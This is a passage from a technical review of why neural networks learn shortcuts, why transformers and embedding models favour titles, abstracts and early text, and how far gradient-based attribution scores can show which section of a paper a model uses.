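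The threshold is only a rough guide, because the proof depends on several approximations. It treats the network as infinitely wide and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic curve. It also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together, which would make both features almost perfect predictors, unlike features that are right 85% or 90% of the time. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure, and the threshold uses only its sign. So the theory predicts which feature should matter more to the network, but not whether the difference would be noticeable at a ratio of 1.25. Many of the experiments used much larger ratios, such as 32 or 64.

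### Shortcuts in unbalanced data

Linear networks trained with squared error can also favour a shortcut if most of the training examples contain it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied clustered data in which the shortcut matches the label in the large clusters but not in the small ones. They showed that, for clusters whose centres are about equally far from zero, directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns those directions first.

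Their result about the end of training is more important, because a feature that is learned first could lose its lead later. Imbalance has a lasting effect only when the examples within each cluster are scattered. Suppose two clusters lie in perpendicular directions, each centred at a distance of 1 from zero, and one holds 95% of the examples. If the points in each cluster have a variance of 1, the formula from Lim and colleagues gives the large cluster's direction a final weight of 0.49 and the small cluster's 0.05. If the variance is only 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98.

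This is consistent with the linear result of Hermann and colleagues, whose proof concerns amplification and assumes almost no scatter. Much of this effect would also count as legitimate under their measure of bias, since a linear model that gives more weight to common cases may be making the best use of its training data. The effect is still a shortcut if those cases become rare.

Lim and colleagues use the result to qualify the explanation of Puli and colleagues, who attributed shortcut learning to cross-entropy's tendency to keep enlarging margins. A known remedy is to penalise large outputs. Lim and colleagues proved that, for a linear network, a very strong penalty moves the decision boundary to where squared error would have put it, and squared error also favours large clusters. Large margins can therefore cause shortcut learning, but removing them does not always prevent it.

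Their evidence from realistic networks is weaker. In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, "shortcut labels" matched the network's top eigenfunctions slightly better than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, so some agreement is unsurprising. For Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the difference averaged 0.015 and varied by 0.045 across five runs.

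*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simpler condition for simplicity bias that combines imbalance with amplification. It considers a linear model with a core feature that is always right and a spurious feature that is right in a share α of the examples. Simplicity bias occurs when the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength. Under the same condition, the spurious feature's weight starts to grow faster than the core feature's. The spurious feature must be more than five times as strong as the core feature if it is right 60% of the time, but only more than 1.11 times as strong if it is right 95% of the time.

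### Exceptions and larger datasets

After a network has learned a shortcut, most of the remaining gradient comes from examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) worked out how much effect these exceptions can have. In their data, every input value is +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. Neither value predicts the label on its own. A third value matches the label in all but a small share of examples, and the remaining values are noise.

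They followed a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs through training by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. The network's response to the third value, the shortcut, grows faster at first than its response to the pair. Each response initially grows at a rate proportional to its size plus a constant, and the constant is smaller for the pair by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs, which is 10 with 100 inputs and 100 with 10,000. Once the response to the shortcut is large, the network classifies most examples with a wide margin, so the gradient shrinks and learning of the pair almost stops.

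LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network gets nearly all ordinary examples right and nearly all exceptions wrong when trained on about as much data as would be enough to learn the pair if the shortcut were absent. But the proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows.

When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share of exceptions fixed and large enough, simulated networks did learn the pair, after about 500 steps in one set of runs. The networks' response to the shortcut rose, then fell, but never disappeared. Separate groups of hidden units handled the shortcut and the pair. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for how fast an idealised hidden unit learns the pair after learning the shortcut. The rate is 0.40 if 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so learning takes more than four times as long with the rarer exceptions.

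Dataset size matters for a related reason. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description includes the rule itself, which takes a fixed number of bits, and corrections for the rule's bad predictions, which take more bits with every example. A simple shortcut takes few bits to describe but needs more corrections, so its total description grows faster as examples are added.

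Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the data with a shortcut rule takes 100 bits plus 0.3 bits per example, while using the intended rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut gives the shorter description for fewer than 4,500 examples, and the intended rule does for more. Marty and colleagues estimated such switching points for a version of Colored MNIST, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually rather than in the sudden jump that the theory predicts.

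More data did not always help. In some tests, each digit image also had a small watermark that was highly predictive but took many examples to learn. At intermediate dataset sizes, a preference for simple features kept networks relying on the digit's shape, but they switched to the watermark once they had enough data to learn it.

### The choice of optimiser

If training produces the bias, changing the training procedure should change it. Li and colleagues argue from evolutionary game theory that computing the gradient from the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts, whereas small random batches favour the core feature. Their argument assumes that the network contains a separate part for each feature. In their experiments on Colored MNIST, networks learned colour first and relied more on the digit later. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, and random noise in the images increased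 it. Small batches may not remove the bias, though, since LaBonte and Muthukumar's network showed it despite being trained on random batches.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. In a simplified linear setting, ordinary gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. The researchers then trained an image network on handwritten digits, with one extra pixel in each picture whose position indicated the correct digit.

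When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, and the network trained with stochastic gradient descent did better on digits without the pixel than the one trained with Muon. The Muon network did better when the pixel was bright, so learning the strongest feature first is a disadvantage only if that feature is the shortcut.

### Is the bias in the network or in the data?

Hermann and colleagues conclude that a tendency to learn shortcuts is a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear networks. Their best evidence is that the bias increased when they added layers or nonlinear units while holding the data fixed, so the data can't explain the increase. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored perfectly predictive features in favour of a simpler, less accurate one, which also suggests that something in the training process contributes to the bias.

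But much of the other evidence shows the same kind of network behaving differently on different data. Bird size, the share of exceptions and the number of examples all changed which feature a network used, as did the network's initial weights. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in a collection where 95% of cats and 5% of dogs were dark. The network relied on colour when it started from random weights, but mostly on the animal's other features when it had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats.

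Nonlinear networks probably tend to favour features that are easy to extract, while the data and any earlier training determine which features are easy and whether the tendency does much harm. It is too strong to say that every network will end up with a harmful shortcut. The theorem of Hermann and colleagues concerns how sensitive an idealised network with one hidden layer is to one feature relative to another, and it allows the network to be more sensitive to the core feature if that feature is easy enough to extract.

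Nearly all the exact results come from toy settings. The proofs cover linear networks or networks with one hidden layer, usually with two features defined in advance. Colored MNIST and the joined images are artificial too, and even Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The CelebA experiments use natural photographs and show that networks overuse certain features, but they isolate the cause less cleanly. None of these experiments used long documents, where the features are harder to define and an abstract may be easier to use because of its position, length or wording.

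ForeCite also started from a pretrained language model, so the features it could easily extract depended partly on its pretraining text. Training it on more papers might not have made it use the body more. Marty and colleagues argue that extra data favours the more complex rule only if that rule predicts the labels better. If an abstract contains most of what the body can reveal about future citations, learning to use the body would improve the model's predictions only slightly.

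## What makes titles, abstracts and openings easier to use than the body?

An abstract comes near the start of a paper, states its message in a few hundred words, and says things that later sections repeat. Software that truncates long inputs keeps the abstract, and language models have probably seen many more abstracts than full papers. Any of these differences from the body could make an abstract more available to a network, meaning easier to extract. Researchers have isolated the effect of position by moving the same text around. The effect of truncation needs little proof, because a model can't use text it never receives. The evidence for the other causes is mostly indirect.

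### How attention treats early text

Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's representation with a weighted average of information from other tokens. A function called softmax produces the weights by turning relevance scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Text-generating models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

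This gives early tokens an advantage that grows with depth. Suppose each token in a three-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token's representation draws equally on all three tokens. But the second token's representation is now half made up of the first token, so after two layers the last token draws 61% on the first, 28% on the second and 11% on itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that in networks made only of causal attention, almost all the influence ends up with the first token as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text's content.

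Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's representation past the attention step unchanged. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) showed that these connections give the last token a direct route to the output, so influence is high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. Without residual connections, a token's influence in Chowdhury's formula is proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1), where x is its position as a fraction of the text and H is the number of layers. A token a tenth of the way through the text then has 3.3 times the influence of one at the midpoint with two layers, and about 37 times with four.

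Chowdhury found this U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, and a pretrained version kept the same overall shape. Chowdhury measured influence with gradients, as Hull and Bihlo did for ForeCite, so some of the influence that saliency maps show for titles and abstracts could come from their position in the input. Repeating the gradient analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much. Chowdhury does not claim that this measure tracks how well a model retrieves information.

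Positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is, often have the opposite effect. One kind lowers the relevance score by an amount m for every token of distance. In a single layer, this favours the nearest tokens. Wu and colleagues calculate that over t layers, the most influential token lies about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. If m is 0.1, that is 19 tokens back with two layers and 228 with 24 layers. RoPE, a popular alternative, encodes position by rotating the numbers that attention compares, and weakens distant attention much more gently.

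Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks still favoured earlier items more than shallower ones did. When the training data always put the match first or last, networks with positional encodings did well at both ends and worse in the middle. That pattern did not appear with balanced training data, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

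Attention also spreads over more tokens in longer texts. If one relevant token scores 5 points higher than every other token, softmax gives it 13% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.15% in a text of 100,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every token's attention weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that this dispersion causes models to miss the right document in very long inputs. One remedy it studies multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the input's length, so the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens widens as the text grows.

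Thinning does not favour openings, though. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that if all positions have the same expected score, the share of attention that goes to an opening of fixed length falls towards zero as the text gets longer. On that assumption, a 300-token abstract would get 5% of the attention in a 6,000-token paper. Thinning can make a single fact deep in the body hard to pick out, but it can explain a preference for the abstract only if something else already gives the abstract higher scores.

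### How much of "Lost in the Middle" remains?

Liu and colleagues described the best-known position effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. Moving it to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

The effect is much smaller in recent models on this kind of task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions per language, each with 20 documents, and put the document with the answer in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. DeepSeek-V4's gap was wider in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Most models still had a slight U-shape, but it flattened in the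 DeepSeek models when they reasoned at length before answering.

A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, so it could be partly due to chance. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also inexact, because Li and colleagues chose the other 19 documents at random, while the original test used documents that a search system had picked as relevant to the question. Relevant documents are harder to rule out.

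Larger failures still occur when the surrounding text competes with the target. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a school maths problem placed in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the rest of the text was unrelated prose, the five older models did about equally well in both places at 8,000 tokens. When it consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions, moving the target problem from the end to the middle changed accuracy by no more than 6 points for three of the four newer models, even at 64,000 tokens, and lowered it by 32 points for the fourth. When the other problems had no solutions, all four newer models did worse in the middle at every length, by 16 to 56 points.

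Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop may come from confusion over which problem to solve. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Each condition used only 50 problems, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

These results don't show a general preference for openings. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favoured text nearest the end of the input, and that on long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. The literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) likewise concludes that the direction and strength of the bias vary with the model, input length and task. When a model reads a whole paper before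 making a prediction, the abstract is near the start of a long input, where some long-context models do worst.

Training can change the pattern too. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages located anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This greatly reduced the model's tendency to miss information in the middle of a text.

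### Early text in document search

The evidence that models favor openings is much stronger for embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that a search system can find the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. One vector has to represent the whole document, and the opening often influences it too much.

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) sorted 92,749 questions by how far into a passage the answer began. It scored each search system out of 100, based on how high the system ranked the right passage in its top ten results. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85.2 when the answer began in the first 100 characters and 71.1 when it began after the first 500. BM25, an older method that matches keywords wherever they appear, scored 76.6 and 79.5 on the same two groups of questions. Rerankers, which read the query and the passage together,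 were also nearly unaffected by position.

Answers that begin late can occur only in longer passages, which may be harder to represent wherever the answer is. *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared positions only among documents of similar length. The average score of ten models was 18% lower at the worst position than at the best for documents of up to 512 tokens, and 41% lower for documents of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. Most models favoured the beginning, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end of longer documents, although it had been nearly neutral on the short passages in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*.

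Openings may also have better content, so experiments that move the same text to different places are more convincing. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) moved the sentence containing the evidence to different positions in a document and found that search models scored the document highest when that sentence came first. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran's *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found that inserting irrelevant text or deleting text at the start of a document changed its vector by up to 12.3% more than doing so at the end.

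In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and rearranged them so that each article appeared in every position. The document's vector was consistently most similar to whichever article came first. In one model, they traced this partly to attention being concentrated on the earliest text. Spreading the attention more evenly, without retraining the model, made later articles easier to find.

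Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested whether training data could teach a model to concentrate on the start of a text. They had a language model write questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles, and kept only questions for which three rerankers agreed on the right section. They then trained eight transformers on about 41,000 examples each time, changing only where the relevant text was.

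All eight models learned to favour the position that their training data favoured. For answers in the first 100 characters of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 67.2 after training on beginnings and 41.5 after training on ends. For answers after the first 500 characters, it scored 40.7 after training on beginnings and 70.2 after training on ends. Training equally on all three positions reduced sensitivity to position by 57% to 87%, compared with the most sensitive version of each model.

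The position of relevant text in training data is the most clearly isolated cause in this subject. It also fits the idea of a shortcut, since position helps to identify the right document in unbalanced training data but stops helping when the data change. Yu and colleagues point out that in MS MARCO, a dataset used to train many search models, the relevant passages are concentrated near the start of documents. Ordinary tests can hide the problem. Evidence in FEVER, a standard benchmark, also tends to come early, and models trained only on beginnings averaged 49.1 on it, compared with 35.7 for models with balanced training.

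The experiment shows that training can produce a preference for early text, but it used search models and artificial questions, so it doesn't show that the preference in ForeCite has the same origin.

### Lead bias in news

News is an extreme case, because journalists usually put the most important facts first. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) trained a network to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Its best model scored 39.5 on ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between a summary and one written by a person. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3. The model also did better when given the first 400 tokens of an article than when given the first 800.

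A preference for the opening, known as lead bias, is therefore a good strategy on such articles, because the opening predicts what a human summary will contain. The preference becomes a shortcut when the same model has to summarise a text that builds up to its main point, such as a court judgment with its ruling on the last page. Authors also put their main findings in abstracts, so a model can learn to favour abstracts without any built-in bias towards early text.

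### Truncation and the supply of titles

Every transformer has a maximum input length, and software usually cuts off whatever exceeds it. Even abstracts can be too long. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) ran ten embedding models on the titles and abstracts of 500,000 publications. One model's 256-token limit truncated 49.58% of these texts, and another's 384-token limit truncated 20.16%. The first model would receive about 4% of a 6,000-token paper.

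Truncation during training can matter even if a model later accepts longer inputs. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, KaLM-Embedding-12B scored 74.0 on documents of at most 512 tokens but 27.7 on documents of about 1,500 to 2,000. They plausibly link the decline to training on mostly short inputs, but did not check this by retraining the model on longer documents. Some papers in ForeCite may also have lost part of their body before the model could use it.

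Models can also do better with short texts than with full texts because more short texts are available for training. *Using Deep Learning for Title-Based Semantic Subject Indexing to Reach Competitive Performance to Full-Text* (Mai, Galke and Scherp, 2018) compared models that assigned subject labels to publications in economics and medicine. Full-text models did better when both kinds trained on the same number of publications. But for many publications only the title was available, so titles outnumbered full texts by about 15 to 1 in economics and 20 to 1 in medicine. When the title models could train on all the titles, the best one beat the best full-text model by more than 9% in economics and came within 3% of it in medicine.

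The larger supply of titles made up for the smaller amount of information in each one. This advantage doesn't apply to ForeCite's training, because its titles came with the rest of the paper. A title is a poor substitute for an abstract in some tasks. Treny Ortega found that giving the models only titles changed much of the list of papers they placed closest to a given paper.

### Wording, repetition and pretraining

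Dense wording is a plausible cause because an abstract states the topic, method and result and little else. The citation models of Hoepner and colleagues provide some support. They did better with titles and abstracts than with introductions, even though each part was at the start of its own model's input, so position can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't isolate wording, because titles and abstracts also differ from introductions in length and content. A cleaner test would rewrite an abstract in looser prose while keeping its facts and position the same.

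Repeating a text sometimes helps models use it. When Zhang and colleagues put the maths problem in the middle of the input twice, one model's accuracy rose from 22% to 70% and another's from 40% to 92%, although a third stayed at 4%. A paper's main finding, which recurs in several sections, should therefore be easier to use than a detail that appears once. This explains why a model might favour the finding, but not why it would take the finding from the abstract rather than the conclusion. Gradient starvation could explain that preference if the network learns to extract the finding from the abstract first. Nobody appears to have tested this on scientific papers.

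Exposure during pretraining is the hardest cause to test. Abstracts are easier to obtain than full papers, so language models have probably trained on more of them. The closest evidence comes from Schuhmacher and colleagues, who also mixed languages within documents. English articles remained well represented even when they came late in the document, whereas German articles in the same positions did not. English is much more common in training data, so familiarity may have offset the disadvantage of a late position. But languages differ in other ways too, so a proper test would require pretraining two models that differ only in the number of abstracts in their training data.

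Separating position from content in a model like ForeCite would take much less work. Researchers could move the abstract to the end of each paper, put a passage from the methods section at the start, and repeat the saliency analysis. The abstract's content or wording would be the more likely cause of the high scores if they moved with it, and position would be if they stayed at the start. Retraining the model on the rearranged papers would then show whether the original had learned where abstracts usually appear.

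## What can attribution methods say about which section a model uses?

Moving the abstract and repeating the saliency analysis would be informative only if saliency scores reliably show what a model uses. Researchers compute these scores in several ways, which can give different results for the same word in the same text.

### Gradients and saturation

Let f be the model's output, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the numbers it receives as input. Three common methods score input i as follows:

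- Gradient saliency is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output as xᵢ changes slightly.
- Gradient times input is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- Integrated gradients is (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα. The integral is the average slope along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that scores each input feature relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image or, for text, vectors of zeros. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

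The average matters because an output can level off, or saturate. For example, a hypothetical model scores papers by f = min(x₁, 1) + 0.1x₂, where x₁ counts mentions of "randomised" and x₂ counts mentions of "placebo". The first "randomised" adds 1 to the score and later ones add nothing. A paper with two mentions of "randomised" and one of "placebo" scores 1.1, of which "randomised" contributes 1.

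| Method | Score for "randomised" | Score for "placebo" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | 0.1 |

At x₁ = 2 the output no longer responds to x₁, so the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the input. Both methods therefore miss the word that supplied most of the score. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a paper with neither word to the actual paper, then multiplies by the change in input. The gradient for x₁ is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1.

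### From tokens to sections

A language model represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has a slope for each number. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list several ways researchers have turned these slopes into one score per token: the mean, the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm), the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm), and the sum of each slope times its input. If a token has slopes of 3 and −3, its mean is 0, its L1 norm is 6 and its L2 norm is about 4.2.

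These choices can reverse a conclusion. For one film review and the same BERT classifier, the L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. The red and green tokens in ForeCite's heatmap indicate that Hull and Bihlo kept the sign of each score. If they did, positive and negative scores can cancel out in a section's average.

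The next choice is how to combine token scores into a score for each section. Here is an invented paper in which every token has a positive score:

| Section | Tokens | Score per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 15 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Abstract | 250 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Body | 6,000 | 0.002 | 12 |

The title ranks first by mean score, at 20 times the body's, but the body ranks first by summed score, with 68% of the total compared with the title's 3%. The mean indicates where changing a single word would matter most, while the sum is closer to a section's total contribution. Hull and Bihlo compared sections using the mean.

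A sum of attribution scores is easiest to interpret when the scores are complete. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* sums scores from SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. These scores are complete, meaning that their total for a patient equals the difference between the model's prediction and its average output. Averaging the scores within each signal instead of summing them would lose this property. Raw gradients don't have it, so their sum is not a share of the output.

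Sums also favour long sections if the scores are noisy and the analyst ignores their signs. An error of 0.001 per token would add up to 6 over a 6,000-token body, more than the abstract's total score in the table.

Attribution methods can also score a group of related features as one unit. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that grouped scores can avoid this problem. Papers contain many such groups because their sections repeat one another.

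### Why a high score doesn't show that a section is necessary

A gradient describes one trained model's response to slight changes, whereas necessity depends on how well another model could do without the section.

Suppose the abstract contains a number a, the body contains a number b, and both equal the right answer in every paper. A model that has learned f = a has a gradient of 1 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b. If researchers remove the abstracts and train again, the new model can learn f = b and be just as accurate. The first model's gradients therefore attribute its output entirely to the abstract, even though a model can do the task without it.

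Redundancy can also make attribution too low. If the model has learned f = min(a + b, 1) and a and b are both 1, the output has saturated and both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients gives each part 0.5. Removing either part leaves the output at 1 and removing both lowers it to 0, but neither the gradients nor the integrated gradients scores show that the parts can replace each other.

A model can rely on a feature that doesn't predict the label by itself. Suppose one feature is the label plus random noise, and a second feature is the noise alone. The second feature is useless by itself, but a model can subtract it from the first to recover the exact label. Statisticians call the second feature a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and several other popular methods all give suppressors importance. These scores can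 correctly show that a model relies on a feature, but they aren't evidence that the feature predicts the label.

### Do the scores change when the model does?

If an attribution method's scores reflect what a model has learned, they should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage.

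The plain gradient's map changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at ReLU units, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a photographed bird, but the signs of the scores lost their correlation with the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

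The outline survives because integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, which copies some of the picture into the map. In text, they could give high scores to tokens with large vectors, whatever the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. The maps from both methods changed, but they still showed the shape of the input clearly enough that an analyst could mistake them for real explanations.

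*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of the test depends on the images. When pictures contained more than one object and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. If a photograph shows only a single object, such as a bird, a map may have little else to highlight.

Attribution scores can also differ between models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks that differed only in their random seed were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The attribution methods may not be at fault, since equally accurate models can rely on different features. So a heatmap from a single training run, like ForeCite's, might look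 different if the researchers retrained the model.

### Removing what the scores point to

One way to test attribution scores is to delete the highest-scoring parts of the input and see whether accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall simply because the model has never seen inputs with parts deleted. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

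They therefore trained new networks after each removal. If a method finds important pixels, removing its top-scoring ones should reduce the new networks' performance more than removing pixels at random. On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random choice. Two methods did much better than random. Both compute scores for 15 noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squared scores and the other takes the variance of the scores.

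This test is too harsh on methods that correctly identify a redundant cue. In the library example, a perfect attribution method would attribute the first network's answers entirely to the title. Yet removing the titles and retraining would raise accuracy from 90% to 100%, so the method would appear to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed. The test can also be too lenient. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that blurring an attribution map can often improve its result, even though blurring can't add information about the model.

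*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for faithful attribution scores. The scores must predict what happens when the input changes, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people usually want to know about large ones. Deletion fails the second unless the training data included inputs with missing parts.

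*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that researchers have used several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Some check how far the output falls without the top-scoring features, and others check how much of it remains with only those features. Another checks whether the scores add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients passes this check automatically because it has this property, called completeness, by design.

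How well an attribution method appears to work depends heavily on the measure. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested a method that traces influence through the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the method outperformed direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. These comparisons altered the input without retraining the model, so they have the weakness that Hooker and colleagues identified.

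*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of directly changing 116 features inside a model. For a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26) and almost not at all with its direction (−0.05). The results for a nonlinear classifier were similar. The linear classifier's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. The experiment tested internal features rather than words, but it is a reason for caution about claims that a certain phrase raises or lowers a forecast.

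### Finding a planted shortcut

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting a shortcut, so that they know in advance what the model uses. Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments and set the labels according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In others, a token counted only if a second one was present, or the order of two tokens determined the label. Models trained on these texts classified new ones with at least 99.7% accuracy, while models that had never seen the shortcut scored 50%, so the planted tokens had to be the most important ones.

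Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did badly at finding even simple shortcuts, while a method that researchers had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Small choices, such as which norm to use, significantly affected the results. A ranking of methods on one model may therefore be a poor guide to which will work on another.

People often don't know what shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared networks that depended on the mark with networks that didn't.

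Attribution methods could locate the visible tag when given images that contained it, but they also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. For dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that depended on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it, so someone who trusted these maps would have suspected the wrong network.

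None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Length and writing style are also spread across a paper, so a heatmap of individual tokens has no obvious place to show them.

The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4 out of 5. Attribution maps lowered it to 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had received both a warning and results from a different method, which tests whether a model depends on concepts the user names.

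*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Researchers already suspect titles and abstracts and can see where they are, so the task is easier for these sections, and the greater danger is false alarms.

### What the scores can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, scores from such methods aren't guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to changes in an input.

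With one input and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 1 to equal f(1) − f(0). The functions min(2x, 1) and max(0, 10x − 9) both rise from 0 to 1, so both receive a score of 1, even though at x = 1 the first is flat and the second has a slope of 10. The plain gradient distinguishes them, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always works for small enough changes, but that guarantee does not cover a change as large as deleting an abstract.

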